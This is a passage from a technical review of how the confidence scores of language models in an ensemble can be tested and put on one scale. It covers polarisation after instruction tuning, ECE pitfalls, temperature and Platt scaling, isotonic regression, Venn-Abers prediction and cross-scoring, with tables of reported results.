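There are exceptions to the general decline in calibration. *Unveiling Uncertainty* (2024) tested LLaVA and Qwen-VL models, which read images as well as text, and calibration improved after fine-tuning more often than it got worse. The fine-tuning was supervised, which would fit the pattern. The label "instruction-tuned" is therefore little help in interpreting an ensemble member's scores, because it covers training recipes with opposite effects on calibration.

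### Option letters from three types of model

Müller and colleagues extended the GPT-4 comparison to base, instruction-tuned and reasoning models. They tested up to 20 open models from five providers (OpenAI, Mistral, Meta, Qwen and Google), including two that DeepSeek had retrained. The 25,316 multiple-choice questions came from MMLU, school mathematics, school science and GPQA (graduate-level science). Each prompt included three solved examples. In the final runs, software forced the model to finish with one of the letters A to D, and the score was the renormalised probability of the most likely letter.

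The three types already differed in how readily they answered with a letter at all. Before the authors added the forcing, they measured the total probability on the four letters under each of their prompts. These are the averages for two of them:

| Type of model | Detailed instructions | Plain question ending "The correct answer is" |
|---|---|---|
| Base | 0.24 | 0.59 |
| Instruction-tuned | 0.99 | 0.36 |
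| Reasoning | 0.70 | 0.09 |

The chosen prompt was the detailed one, which had the best overall average. It suited the instruction-tuned models almost perfectly but the base models badly, so renormalising scaled up the base models' probabilities much more. None of the prompts tested suited both types of model equally well.

After renormalisation, the instruction-tuned models mostly put nearly all the probability on one letter, and their answers clustered in the highest-confidence bin. Müller and colleagues call this polarisation. They distinguish it from overconfidence because a polarised model's scores hardly vary from question to question, while an overconfident model's scores are too high but can still vary. The effect appeared in most instruction-tuned families, with a few exceptions among Mistral's models.

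ECE got worse too, but unevenly, and the authors warn against reading much into that, since a polarised model's ECE mostly reflects its accuracy.

They also argue that temperature scaling cannot repair polarised scores, because the gaps between the logits have grown so large that differences among those gaps are mostly noise. They did not test this, and it may not hold for every model, given the earlier evidence that accurate chat models' option scores can predict correctness even when miscalibrated. Finding out whether scores between 0.99 and 1 still rank answers usefully requires labelled answers from the model in question.

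### Where the doubt goes in reasoning models

When a model resolves doubt during its reasoning, the probability of its final answer letter no longer reflects that doubt. Training for reasoning often rewards the model for a correct final answer, and this reward does not require the last token's probability to reflect any earlier doubt.

This account fits gpt-oss and Magistral, which were nearly certain of their final letters, but not DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen3, whose probabilities stayed spread across the letters. Müller and colleagues note that the models split by provider rather than by size or architecture, so they suspect that training is the cause.

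In the experiment, Magistral rarely finished its reasoning, so the researchers cut it off after 4,096 tokens and appended a sentence saying that it should now give the label it considered most correct. That sentence may account for some of Magistral's certainty. The two DeepSeek models were distilled, meaning that DeepSeek had trained existing Llama and Qwen models to reproduce the written output of the full DeepSeek-R1. Because this is supervised training, their better-behaved scores may be weak evidence of how reinforcement learning for reasoning affects scores.

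Sampling many answers to the same question can reveal uncertainty that the final token's probability misses, but the share of samples that give the same answer has its own distortions as a confidence score. In *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts*, base models that were calibrated when they answered mathematics problems directly were no longer calibrated when they reasoned first. On GSM8K, a set of school-level problems, their most common answer was almost always right but often had only a weak plurality, so the score was too low. Instruction-tuned models that reasoned first were also underconfident on GSM8K, but they were overconfident on harder competition-style problems.

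According to the paper, a model cannot predict from the question which final answer its reasoning will reach, so pretraining had no simple adjustment to make. To test this, a small add-on for Qwen2.5 base models of five sizes was trained to predict the spread of the model's final answers on GSM8K without any reasoning. Where the add-on predicted well, the model was also well calibrated.

A reasoning model in an ensemble can assign its last token a probability near 1 even though its answers vary when the same question is repeated, and neither that probability nor the rate at which its answers agree has to match its accuracy.

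### Less accurate models that score just as high

A model that knows less should give lower scores. Pretraining encourages this because its loss penalizes misplaced certainty. A reward for right answers doesn't encourage it, because in the example above, $q = 1$ is the best choice whether A has a 99% or a 51% chance of being right.

If a model is overconfident throughout, its ECE can be no higher than its error rate, and it reaches that limit when it scores every answer at 1.0. On MMLU, after post-training, Gemma 3 4B got 42% of the questions wrong and had an ECE of 0.42, while Gemma 3 27B got 26% wrong and had an ECE of 0.25. Both therefore appear to have scored nearly every answer close to 1, although the smaller model made far more mistakes. The ECEs of the two Qwen3 models were 80% to 90% of their error rates, and those of the two Llama models were just over half.

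An ensemble that picked the answer with the highest raw score would therefore probably choose Gemma 3 4B's answer in most cases where it differed from Llama 3.1 70B's. Gemma 3 4B is the least accurate of the six models, 21 percentage points behind Llama 3.1 70B.

Equal scores from the same model can also mean different things when the questions get harder. Müller and colleagues found much higher ECE on school mathematics and GPQA than on MMLU, because scores stayed high while accuracy fell. Two ensemble members whose scores are comparable on general knowledge may therefore not be comparable on physics, if only one of them is good at physics.

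### Equal accuracy, opposite errors

An ensemble can be unsafe even when its models are equally accurate. Saukkoriipi, Hernandez and colleagues (2026) provide an example in *Automating Clinical Information Retrieval from Finnish Electronic Health Records*. They asked open models 1,664 questions about the records of 183 patients who had been through breast cancer screening, diagnosis or treatment. The records were mostly in Finnish, and an oncologist had supplied the correct answers. They gave each model the whole record and a list of possible answers.

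The study scored each option by averaging the log-probabilities of its tokens and applying the softmax across options. This is equivalent to dividing the geometric mean of the option's token probabilities by the sum of these means over all options. The study used these scores to test the calibration of 11 instruction-tuned models and reported bias as well as ECE. Bias is the mean score minus accuracy, so a negative value means underconfidence.

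| Model | Accuracy | ECE | Bias |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-70B | 95.7% | 0.123 | −0.123 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 95.0% | 0.039 | +0.038 |
| MedGemma-27B | 93.7% | 0.193 | −0.193 |
| Gemma-3-27B | 94.1% | 0.045 | +0.023 |
| MedGemma-4B | 73.9% | 0.156 | −0.007 |
| Gemma-3-4B | 72.5% | 0.238 | +0.114 |

Adding the bias to the accuracy gives the mean score, which is 0.83 for Llama-3.1-70B and 0.99 for Llama-3.3-70B. These are real examples of models B and A, respectively. A rule that takes the higher score would usually follow Llama-3.3-70B, even though the other model is at least as accurate. The two probably share their pretraining, since Müller and colleagues pair the base version of Llama-3.1-70B with the instruction-tuned Llama-3.3-70B. If so, a change in post-training was enough to turn underconfidence into overconfidence. The mean scores of MedGemma-27B, an adaptation of Gemma 3 for medicine,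 and Gemma-3-27B are even further apart, at 0.74 and 0.96.

Five of the 11 models were underconfident, which is surprising given the evidence that post-training inflates scores. The scoring formula may be part of the reason. For options that are all $m$ tokens long, taking the geometric mean divides the log-probabilities by $m$, which flattens the scores. If two options of two tokens each have probabilities of 0.96 and 0.04, the formula turns them into 0.83 and 0.17. But the formula cannot explain the gap between the two Llamas, because they saw the same options and use the same tokenizer.

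### Three kinds of difference

These causes leave different marks on the scores, and the marks call for different repairs.

The mildest is a scale that is shifted or stretched. If $s$ is the score and $a(s)$ the accuracy of answers with that score, then

$$\log\frac{a(s)}{1-a(s)} = c + d\,\log\frac{s}{1-s}$$

for some constants $c$ (the shift) and $d$ (the stretch). Training that doubles the log-odds of a calibrated model, for instance, turns 0.70 into 0.84 and 0.90 into 0.99. Here $c = 0$ and $d = 0.5$, and anyone who knows those two numbers can recover the original scores.

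Llama-3.1-70B may be a case of this kind. Its ECE, which ignores the direction of each bin's error, is the same size as its bias, in which opposite errors cancel out. The two match only when all the errors are in the same direction, and this model's scores were too low across the whole range. A simple shift would produce this pattern, but so could other curves.

A curve of another shape is harder to correct. For example, a model might be calibrated for scores up to 0.9 but right only 80% of the time on answers it scores higher. No choice of $c$ and $d$ fits such a curve, so correcting it requires a more flexible method and more labelled answers.

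The Finnish results suggest this but don't prove it. MedGemma-4B has a bias of almost zero and an ECE of 0.156, so its scores were too high in some ranges and too low in others, a pattern that a stretch can produce but a shift alone cannot. Llama-3.3-70B had a low ECE but a gap of 0.643 in its worst bin. Given that ECE, the bin can hold at most 6% of the answers, and if it holds only a handful, the gap may be due to chance.

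Weaker discrimination is the one difference that rescaling cannot repair, because rescaling keeps the scores in the same order. Suppose a polarised model is right 80% of the time and its scores carry no information about which answers are right. The best correction gives every answer 0.80. This is still worth doing, because it stops the model's 0.99s from overriding the scores of a more discriminating model in the ensemble. Separating the model's right answers from its wrong ones takes a different signal, such as agreement among repeated answers or a different scoring context, which changed the ranking in Kim and Kang's tests. Developers can also train the model further. *Know When You're Wrong* proposes following reinforcement learning with another round of supervised fine-tuning, on the model's own outputs, to make its confidence reliable again.

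Accuracy at a single score level is not enough to distinguish these cases. GPT-3.5's 55% accuracy at a score of 0.96 is consistent with a stretched scale, a curve that flattens near the top, or scores that no longer separate right answers from wrong ones.

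## Testing and correcting scores with labelled questions

To tell these cases apart, an ensemble's builders need to measure every model's accuracy at many score levels on the same questions. They do this with a calibration set, a collection of questions with known answers that they set aside for testing and correcting scores.

### Comparing accuracy at equal scores

The test has four steps:

1. Collect questions like those the ensemble will face, and reserve part of them for checking any correction later.
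2. Run every member on all of them, with the prompt, answer format and scoring formula it will have in use. Record each answer's score and whether the answer is right.
3. Sort the scores into bins, using the same bins for every member, and plot accuracy against mean score in each bin.
4. Put an interval around each accuracy and compare the members bin by bin.

Suppose model A scores 400 answers between 0.95 and 1 and gets 316 right, while model B scores 100 answers in that range and gets 99 right. A's accuracy is 79% (95% interval about 75% to 83%) and B's is 99% (about 95% to 100%). An answer scored in this range is therefore clearly more likely to be right if it comes from B. The raw scores would have been comparable if both models had the same accuracy at every score.

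Smaller differences need many more answers. Measuring a gap between 79% and 84% to within 5 points takes about 460 answers from each model in the same bin. The usual interval formula assumes independent questions, so its intervals are too narrow when many questions come from one document. Yan and Guo (2026), in *Chinese Decision*, resampled whole source records instead of single questions. On general-knowledge questions, the standard error of accuracy was more than four times the usual formula's estimate.

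Wide bins can mislead too. If A's scores between 0.9 and 1 cluster at 0.99 and B's at 0.91, their accuracies in that bin should differ even if the models have the same calibration curve. Using narrow bins near 0 and 1 avoids this, as does plotting log-odds instead of scores, which spreads out scores near 0 and 1. A polarised model may have no scores in the range where another model has most of its scores. There are then no equal scores to compare, and the only option is to correct each model separately.

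It also helps to redraw the curves using only the questions on which members disagree, because those are where the ensemble has to choose. These questions tend to be harder, so answers scored 0.9 may be right less often than they are overall, and the drop may differ between members.

### Why comparing ECE is a different test

Comparing the members' ECEs is an unreliable shortcut, because a more accurate model can have a lower ECE just by making fewer mistakes. For example, if two models give every answer a score of 0.95 and are right 85% and 65% of the time, their ECEs are 0.10 and 0.30.

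Yang and colleagues show that the same thing happens when scores vary. Let $\mu_1$ be the mean score on right answers and $\mu_0$ the mean score on wrong ones. For a model that is overconfident in every bin, ECE is the mean score minus the accuracy $a$, which works out as

$$\text{ECE} = (1-a)\,\mu_0 - a\,(1-\mu_1).$$

With $\mu_1 = 0.95$ and $\mu_0 = 0.85$, the ECE is 0.13 at 80% accuracy and 0.31 at 60%. The correlation of −0.67 (95% interval −0.81 to −0.45) between accuracy gaps and ECE gaps, mentioned earlier, fits this account.

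To separate the two influences, Yang and colleagues propose three comparisons that control for accuracy:

- The instance-aligned comparison keeps only the questions that both models got right or both got wrong. In the median case, this left 78% of the questions.
- The distribution-aligned comparison keeps all questions but reweights the answers of the more accurate model until its accuracy equals the other's. If the accuracies are $a_A > a_B$, right answers get the weight $a_B/a_A$ and wrong ones $(1-a_B)/(1-a_A)$. For accuracies of 80% and 60%, these weights are 0.75 and 2.
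- The candidate-aligned comparison has both models score the same pool of answers, which contains the answers of both.

They compared small models with large ones, and reasoning settings with lighter or no reasoning, on five question sets. The confidence signals were stated confidence, P(True) and agreement among ten answers. In 72% of 120 cases, at least one controlled comparison reversed the ranking by raw ECE, so the model with the lower ECE no longer looked better calibrated. The share was 70% for P(True), the only signal of the three read from token probabilities. Reversals were more common when the models' accuracies differed by more than 10 points.

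These results are a good reason to distrust published calibration rankings, but comparisons that control for accuracy don't show which model's answers an ensemble should prefer. The two models that give every answer 0.95 and are right 85% and 65% of the time would be rated equal in such a comparison, because they assign confidence in the same way. An ensemble should still prefer the first model's answers, but it can't be designed to do so from the scores alone, because they are identical.

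Two models can also have different ECEs when their scores are fully comparable. Suppose that for both models, answers scored 0.60 are right 60% of the time and answers scored 0.95 are right 80% of the time. If one model gives 0.95 to nine answers in ten, the other gives it to one in ten, and both give 0.60 to the rest, their ECEs are 0.135 and 0.015. Models whose scores are not comparable can have the same ECE. For example, a model whose scores are all 10 points too high and one whose scores are all 10 points too low both have an ECE of 0.10. *Selecting Open-Weight Language Models for Zero-Shot Intent Classification* (2026) points out that a very inaccurate model can also have a low ECE if it gives low scores throughout.

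### Temperature scaling

When the curves differ, the standard remedy is to fit a separate correction for each member, so that every corrected score approximates the chance of being right. (Correcting the ensemble's combined output and correcting scores without labels come up later.)

Temperature scaling is the simplest correction. If $z_i$ is the logit of option $i$, the corrected probability is

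$$p_i(T) = \frac{e^{z_i/T}}{\sum_j e^{z_j/T}}.$$

A $T$ above 1 flattens the probabilities and a $T$ below 1 sharpens them. The fitted $T$ is the one that minimises the average loss on the calibration set,

$$L(T) = -\frac{1}{n}\sum_{k=1}^{n} \log p_{y_k}(T),$$

where $y_k$ is the right option for question $k$. The calibration set therefore has to name the right option, and the software needs a probability for every option.

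*The Well-Tempered Classifier* (Mattei and Loureiro, 2026) shows that the loss is a convex function of $1/T$, so $T$ is easy to fit with any standard one-dimensional search. At the minimum, the observed loss equals the loss expected if the corrected probabilities were true. If the observed loss is higher, the model is overconfident and $T$ should rise.

Nor does the method need logits. Log-probabilities give exactly the same result, because

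$$p_i(T) = \frac{p_i^{1/T}}{\sum_j p_j^{1/T}},$$

so the method also works with interfaces that return only log-probabilities. Forgetting the logarithm is a real hazard. Wang, Szarvas and colleagues (2024), in *Calibrating Verbalized Probabilities for Large Language Models*, point out that a softmax applied to the probabilities themselves squeezes two-option scores into the range from 0.27 to 0.73. In their example with film reviews, the stated probabilities were too high and needed a $T$ above 1. After this mistake, the fitted $T$ was 0.31.

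With two options, temperature scaling raises the odds to the power $1/T$:

$$\frac{p}{1-p} \;\longrightarrow\; \left(\frac{p}{1-p}\right)^{1/T}.$$

Model A's 0.98 corresponds to odds of 49. With $T = 3$, the odds become the cube root of 49, about 3.66, which is a probability of 0.79. Model B's 0.70 corresponds to odds of 2.33. With $T = 0.5$, the odds are squared to 5.44, which is a probability of 0.84. The corrected scores match the two accuracies, and B's answer correctly ranks higher.

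Each of these temperatures fits only one score level. $T = 3$ also lowers A's 0.90 to 0.68, which makes the score less accurate if A's answers at 0.90 are right 90% of the time. The method assumes that the whole scale is stretched by one factor, with no shift, so $c = 0$ and $d = 1/T$ in the previous section's equation for a shifted or stretched scale. The method therefore never changes a two-option score of 0.5, and with $K$ options it can never lower the top option's score below $1/K$.

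The result also depends on how the remaining probability is divided among the other options. If A gives 0.98 to one of four options and 0.02 to another, $T = 3$ again gives 0.79. If the 0.02 is split evenly among the other three, the result is 0.64.

Fitting the single number $T$ takes few labelled questions, but the model must get some of them wrong. If the calibration set contains no errors, the loss keeps falling as $T$ approaches zero, and the fit pushes every score to 1. A model that is right 97% of the time has about a 22% chance of answering 50 questions without an error. Mattei and Loureiro suggest requiring $T \ge 1$ or adding a little smoothing. Requiring $T \ge 1$ would rule out the correction that B needs, so smoothing is probably the better choice for an ensemble with underconfident members.

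### Platt scaling

A free-text answer has no list of options, only a score and a mark. Platt scaling works with just those two. It corrects a score $s$ to $s'$ by

$$\log\frac{s'}{1-s'} = a\log\frac{s}{1-s} + b,$$

which is an ordinary logistic regression of correctness on the log-odds of the score. It is the shifted and stretched scale of the previous section, with $a$ as the stretch and $b$ as the shift. Setting $b = 0$ and $a = 1/T$ gives a version of temperature scaling that needs only the score.

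The shift $b$ matters when no single temperature fits two score levels. Suppose A's answers are right 79% of the time when their score is 0.98 and 72% of the time when it is 0.90. No $T$ fits both, but Platt scaling with $a = 0.22$ and $b = 0.45$ does. Platt scaling still assumes that the corrected log-odds are a linear function of the original log-odds, so it can't fit scores that are calibrated up to 0.9 if accuracy stays flat above that.

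The slope becomes unreliable when there are few errors or the scores are uninformative. Ma, Schell and colleagues (2026), in *From token probabilities to calibrated confidence*, fitted Platt scaling to P(True) scores on mathematics questions. For Qwen3-4B, which got 94% of one set right, the slope was −0.30, which ranks the model's least confident answers highest. Requiring $a \ge 0$ prevents this, but the slope can then fall to zero. Afrin and Shihab (2026), in *When Accuracy Gaps Fail to Certify*, applied this constraint to fits with 24 labelled answers each. In a fifth of those fits the slope was below 0.01, so every answer got practically the same score. Scores of exactly 0 or 1 have infinite log-odds and need to be clipped before fitting. For polarised models, the fit may then depend on where the scores are clipped.

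For multiple-choice questions, matrix scaling extends the idea by mixing the logits of all $K$ options, with $K^2 + K$ fitted numbers (20 for four options). It could offset a model's preference for the letter A, for instance, but it needs more data and can change which option the model chooses. Mattei and Loureiro prove that temperature scaling is the only correction in this linear family that never changes the model's choice.

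### Isotonic regression and histogram binning

Isotonic regression assumes only that accuracy does not fall as the score rises. It fits the non-decreasing step function closest to the data. The usual algorithm sorts the answers by score, starts with each answer as its own group, and merges neighbouring groups wherever the higher-scored group is less accurate. For example, if five answers in order of rising score are wrong, right, wrong, right and right, the algorithm merges the second and third, and the corrected scores are 0, 0.5, 0.5, 1 and 1.

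The top step in the example has a score of 1 based on only two answers, and an ensemble that takes the highest score would choose that model's answer over every other member's. Larger samples reduce this risk, as do limits that keep corrected scores away from 0 and 1. *Cost-Aware Abstention for LLM-Based IT Ticket Classification* (2026) fits a separate isotonic map for each of eight combinations of model and prompt, using 500 labelled tickets, and tests the maps on different tickets.

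Isotonic regression gives every answer on a step the same corrected score, so it no longer distinguishes between those answers. *Pinocchio* (2026) reports that isotonic regression on 100 labels cut ECE from 0.096 to 0.063 but introduced ties, whereas Platt scaling left AUROC unchanged. In an ensemble, if model A's main step is at 0.83 and model B's is at 0.84, the ensemble picks B's answer whenever answers on those two steps disagree, even though a few more labels might have reversed the order.

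Isotonic regression lowers ECE partly by construction, because both group answers by score in much the same way. *What Confidence Routing Is Actually Doing* (2026) therefore relies on the Brier score, and also checks ECE with bins that hold equal numbers of answers. Both measures improved in its tests, with ECE falling from about 0.27 to between 0.03 and 0.05.

Histogram binning, a cruder method, divides the range of scores into fixed bins and replaces each score with the accuracy of its bin on the calibration set. It makes no assumption about the shape of the curve, not even that accuracy rises with the score. If the bin from 0.7 to 0.8 happens to be more accurate than the one from 0.8 to 0.9, the correction reorders the model's answers. Each bin also needs enough answers to estimate its accuracy. With 20 answers and 80% accuracy, the 95% interval is roughly 18 percentage points either way.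 If a model's scores are polarised, most of its answers fall in one bin and the others are nearly empty.

### Venn-Abers prediction

Isotonic regression gives no hint of which corrected scores rest on thin evidence. Venn-Abers prediction does. Giovannotti and Gammerman (2024), in *Calibrated Large Language Models for Binary Question Answering*, applied it to the "yes" and "no" probabilities of Llama 2 7B. For confidence scores, it works as follows:

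1. Add the new answer's score to the calibration set, marked as wrong, fit isotonic regression, and read off the corrected score $p_0$.
2. Do the same with the new answer marked as right, and read off $p_1$.
3. If a single number is needed, merge the two:

$$p = \frac{p_1}{1 - p_0 + p_1}.$$

If the calibration set has many similar scores, one extra answer changes little, and the pair might be 0.78 and 0.82, which merge to 0.79. If it has few, the pair might be 0.50 and 0.90, which merge to 0.64. The wide gap means the correction itself is uncertain, and the merging formula pulls the score towards 0.5.

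The method guarantees that one of the two numbers is calibrated, but there is no way to know which. The guarantee holds if the new question and the calibration questions are exchangeable, meaning that their order carries no information, as when all are drawn at random from one source. There is no guarantee if the new questions come from a different source. The method also keeps the steps of isotonic regression, which give some questions tied scores.

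Giovannotti and Gammerman used about 2,500 labelled yes/no questions to fit the correction and about 10,000 to test it. Venn-Abers prediction had a lower ECE than temperature scaling with every answer token they tried. It uses isotonic regression, which depends only on the order of the scores, so a sampling temperature that the software applies to two-option scores doesn't change the result. The study covers a single small model from 2023, so it is weak evidence of how large the advantage would be today.

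### What the corrections achieved on mathematics questions

Ma and colleagues tested a setup closer to a current ensemble. Five open models wrote out their reasoning and then a final number, and the raw score was the arithmetic mean of the final answer's token probabilities. The results below are for GSMHard, a set of school-level word problems rewritten with harder numbers.

| Model | Accuracy | Raw ECE | Fitted $T$ | ECE after temperature scaling | ECE after isotonic regression |
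|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 35% | 0.622 | 2.37 | 0.091 | 0.064 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 26% | 0.725 | 2.27 | 0.105 | 0.027 |
| DeepSeek-R1-8B | 32% | 0.637 | 2.15 | 0.100 | 0.068 |
| Qwen3-8B-Thinking | 81% | 0.190 | 3.62 | 0.114 | 0.034 |
| Qwen3-4B-Instruct | 70% | 0.298 | 4.48 | 0.131 | 0.077 |

Both corrections removed much of the calibration error, and isotonic regression removed more in every row. The fitted temperatures differ by a factor of two, so no common temperature would have put these models on one scale. The two Qwen models are the most accurate and needed the highest temperatures. Their raw ECEs almost equal their error rates, which means nearly every answer scored close to 1.

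For such models, a low ECE after correction proves little, since using the model's overall accuracy as the score for every answer would also bring ECE close to zero. Changing the raw score may help more than correcting it. Before any correction, averaging token probabilities over the whole reasoning and the answer gave a lower ECE than averaging over the answer alone in all 15 combinations of model and question set.

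As few as 50 labelled questions brought large improvements. The harder set needed fewer labels than the easier ones because a random sample of hard questions contains more of the confident errors that inform the correction. Ma and colleagues suggest that choosing calibration questions with extra errors could reduce the number of labels needed. But the correction would then be fitted to the wrong accuracy unless the answers were reweighted.

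### What an increasing map can and cannot change

As the previous section noted, rescaling keeps one model's answers in the same order and so can't repair weak discrimination. Afrin and Shihab prove that AUROC stays exactly the same under any correction that takes only the score and always gives a higher result for a higher one. (Temperature scaling with more than two options is a slight exception. It preserves the order of the options within each question, but since its result depends on how the other options share the rest, two answers to different questions can swap places.)

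Correcting the scores can change the order between models, which is the main reason to do it for an ensemble. A's raw score of 0.90 is higher than B's 0.70, but after temperature scaling with the values above, A's score is 0.68 and B's is 0.84. The corrections can therefore make an ensemble more accurate without improving the ranking within any member.

The cut-off for accepting answers has to be reset when scores are recalibrated. In a test by Afrin and Shihab, a system accepted answers scored 0.5 or higher. After Platt scaling fitted on other tasks, with the same cut-off, the share of answers it accepted fell from 74% to 37%, and the average penalty for its decisions rose from 0.507 to 0.728. Declining to decide carried a penalty of 0.5.

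### One temperature for several subjects

Yan and Guo trained small Chinese models to choose among lettered options and fitted one temperature per model on 1,993 questions from four subject areas. For the smallest model, with 0.8 billion parameters, $T$ was 1.108. The ECEs are in percentage points:

| Questions | ECE before | ECE after |
|---|---|---|
| All together | 1.07 | 0.28 |
| General | 3.03 | 1.69 |
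| Medical | 0.17 | 1.13 |
| Legal | 5.70 | 4.03 |
| Financial | 1.50 | 3.06 |

Overall ECE fell by three quarters, but medical and financial ECE rose. Before the correction, the model was overconfident by 3.0 points on general questions and not at all on medical ones. Flattening every score reduced the overconfidence on general questions to 1.4 points, but left the model underconfident by 1.1 points on medical questions and 2.0 points on financial ones. These opposite errors cancelled in the pooled bins, so the overall ECE of 0.28 is lower than the ECE for any single subject.

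The errors are small here because the authors had trained the models for these decisions, but the pattern still matters for ensembles. The single temperature improved ECE in all four subjects for the 2-billion-parameter model, but worsened only financial ECE for the 4-billion-parameter model. Ensemble members that look well corrected overall may therefore differ in how often they are right when they score a medical answer at 0.8. Yan and Guo recommend reporting ECE by subject, and fitting a temperature for each subject when the system can tell which subject a question belongs to. Separate temperatures require more labels, since every member needs enough of them in every subject.

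The same model may need opposite corrections on different tasks. For the probabilities that Claude 3 stated in words, Wang and colleagues fitted a $T$ of 0.64 on film reviews and 1.67 on requests to a voice assistant. The model was underconfident on the reviews and overconfident on the requests, so applying the correction from either task to the other would have made its calibration worse.

### When the questions, the prompt or the model change

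Afrin and Shihab measured how often a correction makes scores worse on a new kind of task. Eight small open models stated the probability that each answer was correct on eight kinds of task, from school mathematics to summarisation. The researchers then applied corrections fitted on one kind of task to another without changing them, in 448 combinations. The average Brier score before correction was 0.414.

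| Correction | Average change in Brier score | Share of cases in which it got worse |
|---|---|---|
| Temperature, from one other task | −0.147 | 13% |
| Platt scaling, from one other task | −0.052 | 34% |
| Isotonic regression, from one other task | −0.078 | 33% |
| Temperature, from all other tasks together | −0.163 | 17% |
| Temperature, from 16 answers on the new task | −0.171 | 9% |

The more flexible methods transferred less well to new tasks, presumably because they also learned the accuracy of the old task. Using sixteen labels from the new task worked better than any correction fitted on other tasks. The scores were stated confidences rather than token probabilities, and each single-task fit used 24 answers, so the percentages may not hold for token probabilities or larger samples. Reusing corrections was no safer with four newer judge models of seven to nine billion parameters.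 Their raw scores were better to begin with, and Platt scaling fitted on other tasks made them worse in 55% of cases.

The difference in accuracy between the two tasks was a weak warning sign. Its correlation with the effect of borrowed Platt scaling was only 0.25, with an interval that included zero, and the correlation nearly vanished when another model had written the answers.

Ma and colleagues found that corrections to token probabilities transferred better from easier questions to harder ones than the other way round. Corrections fitted on GSM8K, the easier set, lowered ECE on GSMHard for both Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen3-4B, but three of the four fitted on GSMHard raised ECE on GSM8K, by 0.19 to 0.24. *SCOPE* (2026) reports the reverse pattern for a cut-off meant to keep errors among accepted answers below 10%. With a cut-off set on an easier test, errors on a harder one reached 20%, whereas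 a cut-off set on a harder test was only too cautious. These findings are compatible because a correction fitted on easy questions can reduce overconfidence on hard ones without reducing it enough to meet a fixed limit.

Using one member's correction for another is even riskier. On GSM8K, applying Qwen3-4B's isotonic map to Llama-3.1-8B's scores raised their ECE by 0.46, and applying Qwen's temperature raised it by 0.66. Qwen's fitted temperature was 3.90 and Llama's was only 1.82, so Llama's scores probably ended up far too low. Llama's corrections barely changed Qwen's scores on the same questions. Each member of an ensemble therefore needs its own correction, even when all members answer the same questions under the same prompt.

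Changing the prompt can have a large effect on error rates or hardly any. *Hierarchical Group-Conditional Conformal Risk Control for Selective Prediction in Language Models* (2026) tested a cut-off meant to limit errors to 10%. When the prompt was reworded in formal language, errors stayed within the limit, at 7.8%. Asking for written reasoning pushed errors above the limit, and a new cut-off based on a few hundred labelled examples reduced them to 6.7%. The failure under the reasoning prompt agrees with Kim and Kang's finding that a correction fitted in one scoring context does not carry over to another.

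Changing how questions are typed can make a model's scores less reliable, and a correction fitted before the change may only partly fix them. In *Recalibrating a Typed-Decision Model in an Afternoon* (2026), putting the input in capital letters cut a model's accuracy from 68% to 50% and raised its ECE from 0.170 to 0.260. Histogram binning fitted on the normal text reduced the ECE on the capitalised text to 0.169, while refitting it on capitalised text reduced the ECE to 0.116.

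Model updates are harder to notice because a provider can change the model behind an unchanged name. An old correction can then make the new model's scores worse. In the Finnish hospital study, a correction fitted on the underconfident Llama-3.1-70B would have raised the scores of Llama-3.3-70B, which were already too high. *Variance-Aware LLM Annotation for Strategy Research* (2026) recommends keeping a fixed set of test items and running it again whenever the provider, model version, numerical precision or sampling settings change. Developers of an ensemble can do the same for each member and refit its correction if its calibration curve has changed.

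### Predicting the temperature of a new task

Labelling questions for every new task is expensive, so some methods try to predict the correction a new task will need from labelled questions in old tasks. *Thermometer* (2024) trains a small network on labelled questions from many tasks. The network takes a language model's internal states on unlabelled questions from a new task as input and predicts the temperature. On MMLU subjects, the predicted temperatures were close to those fitted with labels. Temperatures predicted for the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 model also improved the calibration of the 13-billion and 70-billion-parameter versions.

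Needing internal states seriously restricts the use of these networks in a mixed ensemble. *Towards Universal Calibration for In-Context Classification* (2026) points out that this requirement ties each network to one model architecture, and commercial interfaces don't provide internal states at all. The paper instead proposes CalibFormer, which uses only features of the predictions, so one trained calibrator can work for models and tasks it wasn't trained on.

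All such methods must assume that new tasks resemble old ones in some way. Afrin and Shihab prove that without this assumption, no method can guarantee calibration on a new task from unlabelled questions. They consider two tasks on which the questions and scores look the same, but the model is right 25% of the time on one and 75% on the other. A method without labels must give the same corrected score on both, so it is off by at least 25 points on at least one of them.

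## Putting scores on one scale without labels

Afrin and Shihab's two tasks show that you can't tell how often a model is right from unlabelled questions alone. A method that uses no labels therefore has to assume something instead, such as that all members of the ensemble are about equally accurate, or that a related model is already calibrated. Such an assumption may hold well enough for a given ensemble, but the people building it should know which assumption they are relying on.

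### Every model scores every answer

In an ensemble that takes the answer with the highest raw score, each answer carries the score of the model that wrote it. Cross-scoring breaks this link by having every member score every candidate answer and averaging the results. Agrawal, Aralikatti and colleagues (2025), in *Uncertainty-Aware Answer Selection for Improved Reasoning in Multi-LLM Systems*, use the average log-probability per token. For $N$ models and a candidate answer $y$ of $m$ tokens, the score is

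$$S(y) = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\frac{1}{m}\sum_{t=1}^{m}\log P_i(y_t \mid x, y_1, \dots, y_{t-1}),$$

where $x$ is the prompt. With one answer per model, this takes $N^2$ forward passes (runs of a network over a text), so nine for three models. Each pass handles a whole answer at once because the text already exists. Writing a new answer takes one pass per token.

To see what the averaging corrects, write model $i$'s score for answer $y$ as $a_i + b_i u_i(y)$. Here $u_i(y)$ is the model's support for the answer on some common scale, and the offset $a_i$ and the positive scale $b_i$ are the model's distortions. The difference between two candidates is then

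$$S(y) - S(y') = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} b_i\,\bigl[u_i(y) - u_i(y')\bigr].$$

The offsets cancel because each model adds the same $a_i$ to every candidate. This holds even if a model's offset changes from question to question. The scales remain and act as unequal weights. For one-token answers, a model's scale is one over its temperature, so a model whose training doubled its logits gets twice the weight, whether or not it is more accurate.

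Suppose A scores its own answer −0.1 and B's answer −0.3, while B scores A's answer −1.5 and its own −0.9. If each model scores only its own answer, A's wins, −0.1 to −0.9. If the two models' scores are averaged, B's answer wins, −0.6 to −0.8, because B scores it 0.6 higher than A's answer and A scores it only 0.2 lower. If A's scale were four times as large, so that it still scored its own answer −0.1 but scored B's −0.9, A's answer would have the higher average, −0.8 to −0.9. Averaging therefore eliminates only the offsets between models, although Agrawal and colleagues write that their score eliminates model-specific scales.

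Tokenizers affect the scale too. A model that splits every answer into twice as many tokens divides the same total log-probability by double the token count, which halves the model's weight. Kim and Kang measured a model's tendency to score its own answers higher in the context where it wrote them. This tendency doesn't cancel either, unless it is equally strong in every member of the ensemble.

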